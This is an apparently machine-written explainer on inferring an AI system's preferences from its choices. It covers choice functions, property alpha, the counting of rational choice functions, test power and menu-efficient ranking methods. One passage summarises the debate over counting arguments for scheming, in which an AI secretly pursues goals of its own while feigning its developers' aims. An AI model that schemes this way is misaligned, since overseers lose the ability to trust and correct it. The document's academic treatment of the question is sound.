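# How Much Behavioural Data Is Needed to Identify an AI System's Preferences

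## Menus, choice functions and what it means to identify a preference

Suppose an observer wants to work out an AI system's preferences from the tasks it chooses. There are three tasks: writing a crossword clue (A), sorting a list of names (B) and drafting an advertisement for a house (C). The observer offers the system four sets of options, {A, B, C}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and records what it picks from each. What do these four picks reveal about the system's preferences, and would fewer have been enough?

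Economists first asked this about consumers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what a consumer buys at a given income and given prices. He imposed one consistency condition, that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when they could afford a second never buys the second when they could afford the first. He hoped to do without utility, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala, *Preferences*). The name "revealed preference" came ten years later. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow left out prices and budgets and let the chooser face any subset of a fixed set of options. This is the version that suits an AI system choosing tasks.

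Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, has mostly applied these tools to people. Its standard methods treat human choices as approximately maximising some reward and then try to infer that reward, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. Researchers now study AI systems in the same way, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for doing so. A system that prefers some tasks may steer its users towards them or work less hard on others, and when it acts on a user's behalf, its preferences may clash with the user's. Some philosophers also think that preferences could ground claims about AI welfare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already reports revealed preferences in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes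 about new models. Safety researchers also worry that a model that consistently ranks outcomes in a way its trainers never intended, for instance by valuing people of some nationalities above others, might be forming goals of its own, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) explains.

### Rankings and the condition that replaces them

A *menu* is a set of options from which the system must pick exactly one. A *choice function* gives the option the system picks from every menu. With three tasks as the options, it is a list of four picks, one from each of the three pairs and one from the full set, since a menu with one option leaves nothing to choose. A *ranking* orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, such as 3, 2, 1 for the ranking A, B, C. Choices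 are *rationalisable* if there is one fixed ranking such that the system picks the highest-ranked option from every menu.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that without the ban on ties, every choice function would be consistent with some preference. If a pick only had to be *one of* the best options, a chooser who was indifferent between all the options could pick any of them.

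Here are three ways the system might behave.

| Menu | Steady picks | Cyclic picks | Middle picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | A | A | B |
| {A, B} | A | A | A |
| {A, C} | A | C | A |
| {B, C} | B | B | B |

The steady picks follow the ranking A, B, C. No ranking fits the other two columns, and checking *property alpha* shows this without trying every ranking. The condition requires that an option picked from a large menu is also picked from every smaller menu that contains it. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, trace it to a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff. The cyclic column violates property alpha because the system picks A from all three tasks but C from {A, C}. A different pick from all three tasks would also violate it, since B would conflict with the pick of A from {A, B}, and C would conflict with the pick of B from {B, C}.

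Property alpha is equivalent to following a ranking, and three tasks are enough to show how the proof works. If the system follows a ranking, its pick from a menu is the highest-ranked option there. That option is also the highest-ranked in any smaller menu that contains it, so the system must pick it again. If instead we know only that property alpha holds, we can build a ranking from the system's picks. Its pick from {A, B, C}, say A, goes first. Its pick from the remaining pair {B, C}, say B, goes second, and C goes last. This uses two of the four menus, and the other two, {A, B} and {A, C}, both contain A. Since the system picked A from all three, property alpha implies that it picks A from each pair, which agrees with the ranking A, B, C. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the general case in the same way, by repeatedly removing the winner until no option is left.

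No second ranking can fit the complete list of picks, because any two different rankings disagree about some pair of options, and systems that followed them would pick differently from that pair.

Cyclic picks can cost a system money, which economists illustrate with the *money pump*. Suppose the system has task A. Because it picks C over A, it should be willing to pay a little to swap A for C. It should then be willing to pay again to swap C for B, and once more to swap B for A, which leaves it with the task it started with and three payments poorer. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the trick works only on a chooser who fails to notice it, and they leave readers to judge how much it proves. Wang and colleagues count exposure to this kind of exploitation among the security risks of a system without stable preferences.

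The middle picks are a different sort of failure, because a definite rule produces them. The system orders the tasks by length, with A the shortest and C the longest, and takes the middle one, or the shorter when there are only two. It picks B from all three but A from {A, B}, so property alpha fails. Yet its choices from the three pairs fit the ranking A, B, C. An observer who offered only pairs would infer that ranking and wrongly predict that the system would pick A from the full menu. This matters for the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Zhou and Ackerman, which both offer language models two options at a time.

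A set of choices may not fit any preference ordering. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. Only 15% of about 1,300 sets of answers never violated transitivity, which requires that anyone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. A quarter of the respondents violated it on a set of three packages in which two were the same holiday with its features listed in a different order.

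### Four questions about the same picks

*Testing* means checking whether the picks fit any ranking at all, and *identification* means finding which ranking that is, if there is one. *Prediction* means working out what the system will pick next, and *explanation* means determining whether a ranking inside the system causes the picks. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) treats the first three as separate tasks for consumer data: testing for consistency, recovering preferences and forecasting demand. These three are easy to confuse because the full list of four picks is enough for all of them. With fewer picks, one may be possible when the others are not.

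Suppose the observer has seen only two picks, A from {A, B} and B from {B, C}. If the system follows a ranking, it must be A, B, C. The ranking is therefore *identified*, meaning that it is the only one that fits the data under the stated assumption. But these menus cannot test the assumption itself, because some ranking would fit whatever the system picked from them. The cyclic system, which picks C from {A, C}, makes the same two picks.

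Suppose instead that the system picks A from {A, B, C} and A from {A, B}. This time the picks test whether the system follows a single ranking, because picking B from the pair would have been inconsistent with picking A from all three. The system passes, but the observer still cannot tell whether it ranks B above C. The preference is only *partially identified*, since the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B both fit. Both put A above C, so the observer can predict the pick from {A, C} but not the one from {B, C}.

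*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. If the alternatives would produce the same choices from the menus already offered, repeating those menus will not help, and the observer needs a different menu or a further assumption. Repeated observations still matter because a system may not pick the same option each time it is offered the same menu.

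### What the picks leave open about their cause

Explanation is the exception, because even the complete list of picks does not settle it. The steady picks could come from a system that compares the tasks and takes the best. They could also come from one that goes through the tasks in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough, or the last one if none is. Suppose this second system scores A at 6, B at 9 and C at 2, and accepts any score of 5 or more. It picks A whenever A is on the menu, and B from {B, C}. The ranking that fits its behaviour therefore has A at the top, even though it scores B highest. Economists call this procedure *satisficing*, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that it always yields rationalisable choices.

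A third system might pick whichever task is listed first, without considering what the tasks are. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and takes the one on top. If menus always listed the tasks alphabetically, an AI system with this habit would produce the same steady picks as the other two. The observer can detect the habit by shuffling the list. Wang and colleagues did this and found a large bias towards one position in several models, which they had to remove from their estimates. Shuffling does not expose the satisficer, because it considers the tasks in alphabetical order by name, however the menu lists them.

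Rubinstein and Salant also describe a more extreme case, in which a person has a clear measure of their own happiness but, through some fault, always acts to minimise it. Those choices are also rationalisable, by a ranking that exactly reverses what the person wants.

Here, "preference" means a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense, which leaves open whether the system is conscious or feels anything. Guala defends a similar reading for economics, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on the chooser's beliefs and can be realised by quite different inner workings, in a person or in a committee. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) call the two older camps behaviourists, who hold that a preference merely redescribes how someone is disposed to behave, and mentalists, who hold that it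 is a real state the theory tries to capture.

One objection is that dispositions cannot explain anything. The economist Ken Binmore, a defender of revealed preference, calls it a fallacy to say that someone chose b because b had the higher utility, since on his view the higher number only records that they choose b. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, replies that a disposition can explain a choice in the way causes do if a different disposition would have led to a different choice. That seems right, and it gives an observer grounds to say that the system took the crossword clue because it is disposed to take crossword clues over name-sorting. It does not show that the system consults a stored ranking, which is what people tend to have in mind when they worry about an AI system's goals.

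Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to the choices of seven language models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that good work would bring about an outcome it ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Accurately predicting a model's choices is not, by itself, evidence that the ranking motivates the model in other work. The rankings could still be real, since a ranking might produce a model's choices without affecting its effort.

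### Stated and revealed preference

An observer can also ask a system what it prefers. A *stated* preference is one the system reports when its answer has no consequences, and a *revealed* preference is one it shows by making a choice that has consequences. Property alpha applies to both. A system might consistently say, across every menu, that it would rather sort names than write clues, but then choose to write clues whenever it has to do the task it picks. The observer would have identified two rankings, each from a complete list of picks, and would have to decide which one to care about.

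Stated and revealed preferences are hard to tell apart in a language model, because nearly everything it does is produce text. Wang and colleagues count a choice as revealed only if the model must act on it, so their models name a task on the first line of the reply and then have to carry it out. They therefore reject an earlier experiment that put models in charge of an imaginary runaway trolley and counted the answers as revealed preferences, because the models had no reason to think the choice was real. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, and much work on language models consists of such comparisons.

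### Order and distance

Four picks can give the order of three tasks, but they cannot show whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. The utilities 3, 2, 1 fit the steady picks, and so do 100, 2, 1 and 100, 99, 1. Osborne and Rubinstein state the general rule that any transformation that keeps the numbers in the same order yields another utility function for the same ranking. Utility is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers has meaning, and *cardinal* if the sizes of the differences do too.

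The observer can measure differences in utility by adding lotteries to the menus. For a system that prefers A to B and B to C, the observer can offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The system should take the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and B when *p* is close to 0, with its choice changing somewhere in between. If we set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0, the gamble's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. A change at *p* = 0.9 therefore gives B a utility of 0.9, whereas a change at 0.1 would make B worth only a little more than C.

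The calculation assumes that the system ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a utility function represents preferences in this stronger sense if the chooser weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. This assumption leaves much less freedom to relabel. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that any two cardinal utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all the numbers by the same positive constant and adds another constant. The utilities 1, 0.9, 0 may become 20, 19, 10, and B still lies nine-tenths of the way from C to A. Squaring them gives 1, 0.81, 0, which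 keeps the order but would put the change of pick at 0.81, not where the observer found it. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they do on a thermometer, so one cannot tell from these numbers whether one system wants task A more than another system does.

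## How few of all possible choice functions follow a ranking

A system that picks at random could satisfy property alpha by luck. The chance of this depends on how many choice functions there are and how many of them follow a ranking, both of which are easy to calculate.

With the three tasks, the system can pick either option from each of the three pairs and any option from the full set of three, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. Each ranking produces a different choice function, so *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) treats rankings and rational choice functions as interchangeable. Six of the 24 choice functions therefore follow a ranking.

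The same reasoning works for any number of options *n*. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of menus that contain exactly *k* options, the system has *k* possible picks from each of them. Giarlotta and colleagues multiply these possibilities together to get the total number of choice functions:

T(*n*) = 2^C(*n*,2) × 3^C(*n*,3) × … × *n*^C(*n*,*n*)

Four options give six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, so there are T(4) = 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible choice functions. There are only *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 rankings of *n* options, which is 24 for four options.

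| Options | Menus | Choice functions | Rankings | Share that follow a ranking | Bits to specify any choice function | Bits to specify a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.12% | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 26 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 38.2 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 57 | 1.15 × 10²⁸ | 720 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 93.2 | 9.5 |

The last two columns give the same comparison in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits. For five options, an arbitrary choice function takes about 38 bits and a ranking about 7. The 31-bit gap means that a random chooser is about as likely to follow a ranking as to call 31 coin flips correctly in a row. The gap grows with the number of options, because each new option roughly doubles the number of menus and every menu adds at least one bit. Adding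 a sixth option to a ranking of five takes only 2.6 bits, enough to choose one of six positions for it.

The 0.12% for four options can be derived with a method that *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) uses in its counting. Suppose we offer the system all four options, remove its pick, offer the remaining three, remove that pick, and offer the last two. Whatever the three picks are, they put the options in an order. Eight menus remain, three with three options and five with two, and in each of them exactly one pick agrees with that order. A system that picks at random agrees with the order on all eight with probability 1/3³ × 1/2⁵ = 1/864, or about 0.12%.

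### Counting pairs only

In *Most Minds are Irrational*, Manheim gets much larger shares because he counts only preferences between pairs. *k* items form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, each with two possible preferences, and *k*! of the resulting patterns contain no cycle. The share without cycles is 75% for three items, 37.5% for four, 2.2% for six and about 1 in 10 million for ten.

With six options, 2.2% of pairwise patterns fit a ranking, but only a fraction 6 × 10⁻²⁶ of full choice functions do. The difference comes from the menus of three or more options. Of the 18 choice functions on three tasks that follow no ranking, only six contain a cycle. The other 12 have consistent pairwise choices but a pick from the full set that doesn't match them, like the system that took the task of middle length. With four options, a random chooser whose six pairwise choices are consistent has only a 1 in 324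 chance of making matching picks from the five larger menus.

People's choices can also depend on what else is on offer. Manzini and Mariotti found in an experiment that these menu effects explained more of their subjects' irrationality than cycles did.

### Looser models of choice

Economists have tried to explain choices that follow no ranking with models of *bounded rationality*, in which the chooser uses shortcuts or overlooks some of the options. In one of these, the *rational shortlist method*, the chooser uses one criterion to narrow the menu and a second to pick from the rest. This can explain the cyclic picks from the previous section (A from all three tasks, A over B, B over C and C over A). Suppose the system strikes out the advertisement (C) whenever name-sorting (B) is available, and then takes the highest remaining task in the order C, A, B. From all three tasks, it strikes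 out C and picks A. From {A, C}, it strikes out nothing because B is absent, so it picks C.

A shortlist cannot explain the middle picks, because under that model an option that beats each of the others in pairs must also win when they are all on the menu. The crossword clue (A) wins both of its pairs but is not picked from all three tasks. A model of *limited attention* allows this. In this model, the chooser has a fixed ranking but considers only part of the menu, and removing an option it overlooked does not change which of the others it considers. For example, the system might rank the tasks A, B, C and overlook A whenever all three are present.

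A good fit would mean little if such models could explain almost any behaviour. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that, as the number of options grows, the share of choice functions with any given *hereditary* property goes to zero, provided that at least one choice function lacks it. A property is hereditary if a choice function that has it keeps it when we ignore some of the options and look only at menus made from the rest. Following a ranking is hereditary, because deleting options from a ranking leaves a ranking of the others. Fitting one of the looser models they study is hereditary too, so each of these models can explain only a tiny share of choice functions when there are many options.

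The proof starts from a choice function on *m* options that lacks the property. The share of all choice functions on *m* options that have the property, *s*, is therefore below 1. A much larger set of options can be divided into *p* groups of *m*. No two groups share a menu, so a random chooser's picks in different groups are independent. Since the property is hereditary, it can hold on the whole set only if it holds in every group, which has probability *s*^*p*. This probability approaches zero as the number of options grows, because more options allow more groups.

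For following a ranking, groups of three give *s* = 1/4. Nine options split into three such groups, so at most 1 in 64 choice functions follow a ranking. This bound is very loose. We can tighten it by letting groups share a single option, since a menu of two or more options still cannot belong to both groups. If we arrange the nine options in a three-by-three grid, the rows, columns and diagonals (continuing each diagonal around the edges) give 12 groups, and the bound drops to 1 in 4¹², or about 1 in 17 million. Giarlotta and colleagues use the same method with groups of four, and fit at least 20 of them into 16 options.

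The following table gives their results for four models. For four options, they treat two choice functions as the same if relabelling the options turns one into the other. That leaves 864 choice functions, and only one follows a ranking.

| Model | Explained with 4 options, out of 864 | Largest possible share with 16 options | Largest possible share with 44 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias: keep a default unless something good enough to replace it is on the menu | 6 | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻³⁰⁴ |
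| Rational shortlist | 11 | 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻²⁶⁷ |
| Categorise, then choose: discard whole categories, then take the best of the rest | 304 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶³ |
| Limited attention | 324 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

These figures are reassuring for large sets of options but much less so for small ones. Limited attention can explain more than a third of the possible choice functions with four options and all 24 with three, so no choices a system made with our three tasks could count against it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compared models of this kind on observed choices. The models explained more behaviour than rankings did, but only shortlisting with transitive criteria produced fits that passed a check against randomness. When a ranking fitted approximately, usually only one did, whereas the looser models tended to leave several explanations open.

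### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a system's picks from all eleven menus that can be made from four options satisfy property alpha. A system that follows a ranking always passes this test, while a random chooser passes one time in 864, so passing multiplies the odds in favour of a ranking over random choice by 864. An observer who initially thought random choice 99 times more likely than a ranking should now think a ranking nearly nine times more likely than random choice. Passing is therefore strong evidence against random choice, but it doesn't distinguish a system that compares the tasks from the satisficer in the previous section, which would pass just as reliably.

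But few observers will offer every menu, and the test weakens quickly when menus are missing. Giarlotta and colleagues note that their estimates assume complete data and that partial data need a separate count. For four options, that count is short enough to do by hand.

| Menus offered | Number of menus | Chance that a random chooser passes |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 2 | 100% |
| {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} | 3 | 75% |
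| All six pairs | 6 | 37.5% |
| All six pairs and the full set | 7 | 9.4% |
| All four menus of three and the full set | 5 | 3.7% |
| All eleven menus | 11 | 0.12% |

The five large menus are a much harder test of whether choices follow a ranking than the six pairs are. Each large menu allows more wrong answers, and the menus overlap more. But they can't identify the full ranking, since choices from them never show which of the two lowest options the system prefers.

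Economists call the chance of catching a chooser who does not follow a preference the *power* of the test. The usual measure, from Bronars (1987), *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, is the probability that someone choosing uniformly at random would fail. By this measure, the six pairs have a power of 62.5% and all eleven menus 99.88%. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that without such a figure one cannot tell whether a chooser passed because they were consistent or because the test was weak. In household surveys, for example, if incomes rise every year and relative prices hardly change, people could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, so their choices can rarely conflict.

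A test with high power against uniform random choice may have none against a more realistic kind of inconsistency. The system from the previous section that always takes the first task listed will always pass all eleven menus if the lists are alphabetical. If the observer shuffles the lists, its choices become uniformly random and it fails 99.88% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues suggest simulating the alternative from choices that people actually made. This would be sensible for language models too, since their errors are unlikely to be uniform.

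Power also matters when comparing theories. In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten (1989) studies the score *m* = *r* − *a*. The hit rate *r* is the share of observed cases that a theory predicts correctly, and the area *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows every outcome, as limited attention does with three tasks, has *r* = 1 and *a* = 1, so it scores zero. If 60% of systems followed a ranking on all four menus of those tasks, rankings would score 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Giarlotta and colleagues liken their shares to Selten's hit rate, but by his definitions they are areas, because they are calculated from possible choices rather than observed ones.

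The holiday survey from the previous section had a pass rate of only 15%, but this is far above chance, since someone answering all 36 questions at random would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. The area is therefore practically zero, and the score is about 0.15.

Failing a test is harder to interpret than passing one, because a single slip among eleven picks is enough to fail. For this reason, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the usual test by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly and asking whether the data justify rejecting it in favour of approximate utility maximisation. With four options, a test that allows one wrong pick is still demanding. Only 384 of the 20,736 choice functions are within one pick of a ranking, so a random chooser would pass less than 2% of the time.

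### Why the count does not make trained systems irrational

Almost no choice functions follow a ranking, but that would make a trained AI system almost certain not to follow one only if training were equally likely to produce any choice function. Manheim accepts this, noting that people do not form preferences at random and that he would not believe someone who claimed to prefer an apple to $1,000,000. He also admits that he could have defined the possible preferences as orderings, which would have made every agent rational. He suggests looking at the agents that optimisation actually produces.

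The *principle of indifference* means giving every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise its use in a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The argument, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model needs fairly specific goals to perform well without scheming, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

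Belrose and Pope respond that the same logic would prove that neural networks cannot learn addition. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, and virtually none of the functions that get the 992 examples right do well on the rest. By that logic, the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else. Networks can represent functions that fail in this way. In another experiment Belrose and Pope cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their examples and fail on new ones. Those networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

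*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) also objects that giving every possibility equal probability leads to different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if all choice functions on four options are equally likely, the probability that a system follows a ranking is 0.12%. If "it follows a ranking" and "it does not" are equally likely, the probability is 50%. The paper's own example is Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. This has no correct answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

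Replying to Belrose and Pope, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes defend counting but say that the essay should count settings of a network's weights, which are what training sets, rather than functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more of them because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free to take any value. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, and Byrnes concludes that a proper counting argument never implied that networks would fail to generalise.

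This makes rankings far more probable. Suppose we describe a system's choices over five options by flipping coins. The first flip decides whether the description is a ranking or a complete table of picks, and the remaining flips fill in about 7 bits for a ranking or 38 for a table. The system then has about a one in two chance of following a ranking, compared with 1 in 2.6 billion when every choice function counts equally. That result comes entirely from the choice to use the first flip this way. Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to simplicity arguments, that "simple" is ambiguous and can end up meaning just "likely". Some rules that are not rankings are also simpler than rankings, such as "take the first task on the list", which is shorter than any ranking of five tasks.

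One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that friendly goals would be a tiny minority under almost any reasonable way of sampling AI systems. The author replies that, among all possible genomes for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse, those that produce legs may also be a tiny minority, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives a count less weight the further it is from how training works. That seems about right, and by that standard the plain count of choice functions deserves very little weight, because it leaves out training altogether.

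For preferences, at least, we can look at what training produces. Rankings fitted to the pairwise choices of Zhou and Ackerman's language models predicted far more of the held-out choices than the roughly half we would expect if training had picked the choices uniformly at random.

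## How many menus it takes to find a ranking

If a system follows a ranking and never makes a mistake, an observer can find that ranking from few menus. The number depends on whether the observer can choose the menus and whether they can see each pick before choosing the next menu. To show this, we add translating a recipe (D) and proofreading a bus timetable (E) to the original three tasks. The observer wants to know which of the 120 possible rankings of these five tasks the system follows.

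### Four ways to rank five tasks

Offering all ten pairs reveals the ranking, and an observer who has to fix the list of menus in advance cannot leave out any pair, even if the list also includes larger menus. If A and B turn out to be the two lowest tasks in the ranking, the system picks neither of them from any menu that contains a third task, so only the menu {A, B} can show which is higher.

An observer who can choose each pair after seeing the previous answer needs at most seven pairs to rank five tasks. Suppose the system picks A over B, C over D, and then A over C. The observer now knows the order A, C, D, and that B is somewhere below A. Two more pairs are enough to place E among A, C and D. The observer compares E with C, then with A if the system picked E, or with D if it picked C. B is already known to be below A, so at most three tasks remain to compare it with, and two pairs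 are enough if the observer starts with the middle one. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published the general form of this method in 1959.

No method that uses only pairs can guarantee a full ranking of five options in six picks. Each pick has two possible results, so six picks can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 120 possible rankings. Seven can distinguish up to 128. By the same reasoning, ranking *n* options takes at least log₂(*n*!) pairs, rounded up, and sometimes more. For 12 options this formula gives 29, but a computer search in the 1960s showed that 30 are needed. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proves that 16, 17 and 18 options need 46, 50 and 54 pairs, each one more than the formula gives.

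With larger menus, the observer needs only four, using the method from the earlier sections: offer everything, remove the pick and repeat.

Someone who already knows the ranking can also convey it in four menus, by showing the system's picks from the four pairs of neighbours. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, E, these are A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and the other six pairs follow. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits this count to Rubinstein and explains why fewer examples are not enough. If two tasks are never picked, the examples don't show which ranks higher. So every task but one must be picked at least once, and each menu produces only one pick. This argument holds for menus of any size, so offering everything and removing the picks takes no more menus than learning from someone who knows the ranking.

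| Method | 5 options | 20 options | *n* options |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10 | 190 | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 |
| Pairs, each chosen after seeing the earlier picks | 7 | 62 | at least log₂(*n*!) |
| Offer everything, remove the pick, repeat | 4 | 19 | *n* − 1 |
| Neighbouring pairs, selected by someone who knows the ranking | 4 | 19 | *n* − 1 |

The number of rounds matters as well as the number of menus. *BlitzRank* (2026), which concerns ranking with questions about several options at once, distinguishes the total number of questions from the number of rounds, which are batches of questions sent together. The observer can offer all 190 pairs of 20 tasks in one round, whereas removing each pick and offering the remaining tasks again takes 19 rounds of one menu each. Offering all the pairs might be quicker for a language model that can answer hundreds of prompts in parallel.

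### Why larger menus help

If all 120 rankings are equally likely, each task has the same chance of being picked from the full menu. A pick from *k* equally likely options carries log₂ *k* bits, so the four picks carry 2.32, 2, 1.58 and 1 bits. These add up to log₂ 120, or about 6.91 bits, because no answer repeats information from the earlier ones. A pick from a pair carries at most one bit.

Counting pairs gives the same result. When the system picks A from all five tasks, the observer learns that A beats B, C, D and E, which would have taken four separate pairwise choices. The next three picks settle three, two and one more pairs, for a total of ten.

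This advantage depends on removing each option from the menu once the system picks it. If the observer kept offering large menus with A in them, the system would keep picking A, and the observer would learn nothing about how it ranks the others. Noise also reduces the advantage. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) finds that larger menus still help to identify the best few options when picks are noisy, but with diminishing returns.

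Which pairs the observer sees matters as much as how many. Seven pairs are always enough if the observer selects them well, but seven drawn at random from the ten identify the ranking only one time in six, and nine drawn at random still fail 40% of the time. A random draw has to include all four pairs of options that are adjacent in the ranking, because no other pairs can show the order of two adjacent options.

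### Using what is already known about the options

The observer can find the ranking with fewer menus than any of these counts if they know something about how the options are related. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study options with known positions in a space, where the chooser prefers whichever option is closest to an ideal point that the observer does not know.

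In the simplest case, the positions lie along a line. Suppose the observer knows how long each of the five tasks takes, and assumes that the system prefers tasks closest to some ideal length. The system's choice between two tasks then shows whether its ideal is above or below the midpoint of their lengths. If no two of the ten pairs share a midpoint, the midpoints divide the line into 11 intervals. Every ideal length within an interval gives the same ranking, so only 11 of the 120 rankings are possible. The observer can find the right interval in four questions by starting with the middle midpoint and halving the possibilities each time.

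Four pairs are no improvement on removing each pick from the menu. But with 20 tasks, there are 190 midpoints and 191 possible rankings, so eight pairs are enough, compared with 62 pairs or 19 larger menus without the assumption. Jamieson and Nowak show that the number of possible rankings in *d* dimensions grows roughly as *n*^(2*d*), and that an observer who chooses the pairs well needs, on average, a number of pairs proportional to *d* log *n*.

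Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of this benefit. To find the ranking in the five-task example, the observer needs the midpoints on both sides of the ideal length. If both exist, five pairs drawn at random from the ten include them only 22% of the time. Jamieson and Nowak conclude that an observer who picks pairs at random must ask about almost all of them.

The saving also depends on the assumption being true. If the system actually ranks the tasks by how interesting they are, eight answers about 20 tasks will usually still point to some ideal length, so the observer will infer the wrong ranking without noticing.

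### Menus of a fixed size

An observer may not be able to vary menu size, for instance when a website always shows the same number of products. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) asks what can be learned when every menu has exactly *k* options. A system that follows a ranking will never pick its *k* − 1 lowest options, because any menu of *k* must contain something better. With menus of three, the observer therefore cannot learn the order of the two lowest options, but does not need it to predict any pick from three.

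The method starts with a menu of any three tasks and replaces each task the system picks with one that has not yet appeared. When no new tasks remain, the observer removes the last pick, and the two tasks left over are the ones the system never picks. Either can serve as padding. If E is one of these two, the system's pick from {B, C, E} must be the better of B and C, so the observer can compare pairs of tasks using only menus of three. The total number of menus is proportional to *n* log *n*, as it is when the observer offers pairs.

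The same method works for the system in the first section that took the task of middle length, even though it follows no ranking. Suppose A is the shortest of the five tasks and E the longest. The system picks B from {A, B, C}, then C from {A, C, D}, then D from {A, D, E}. This leaves A and E, which it never picks from a menu of three. With A as padding, it always picks the shorter of the other two tasks, which gives the observer the order B, C, D. The observer can now predict every pick from three tasks without knowing whether this order runs from short to long or from long to short, because the picks would be the same either way.

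Kleinberg and colleagues also show how to tell the two kinds of system apart without finding the order first. The observer takes any four tasks and offers the system each of the four possible menus of three. A system that follows a ranking picks its favourite three times and its second favourite once, while one that takes the middle task picks two tasks twice each. The test assumes that the system always takes the same position in some fixed order, which is weaker than assuming it follows a ranking but still a strong assumption.

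### Learning from random menus

Often the observer cannot choose the menus and sees only the picks a system makes in ordinary use. Computer scientists study this situation as *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". Menus arrive at random, and the observer looks for a ranking that fits all the picks so far. "Approximately" means that this ranking may mispredict a share of future picks, up to some limit ε. "Probably" means that there may be a small chance δ that the share exceeds ε, because the sample could be unrepresentative, for example if it contains the same menu many times.

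*Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) explains that the sampled menus need only be independent and come from the same distribution as future menus. The observer does not need to know how likely each menu is.

We can work out how many menus are enough in three steps:

1. Take one bad ranking, meaning one that mispredicts more than a share ε of picks. The chance that it fits the pick from a random menu is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it fits *m* independent picks is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*).
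2. There are at most *n*! bad rankings. The chance that at least one of them fits all *m* picks is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is less than *n*! × *e*^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (ln *n*! + ln(1/δ)) / ε

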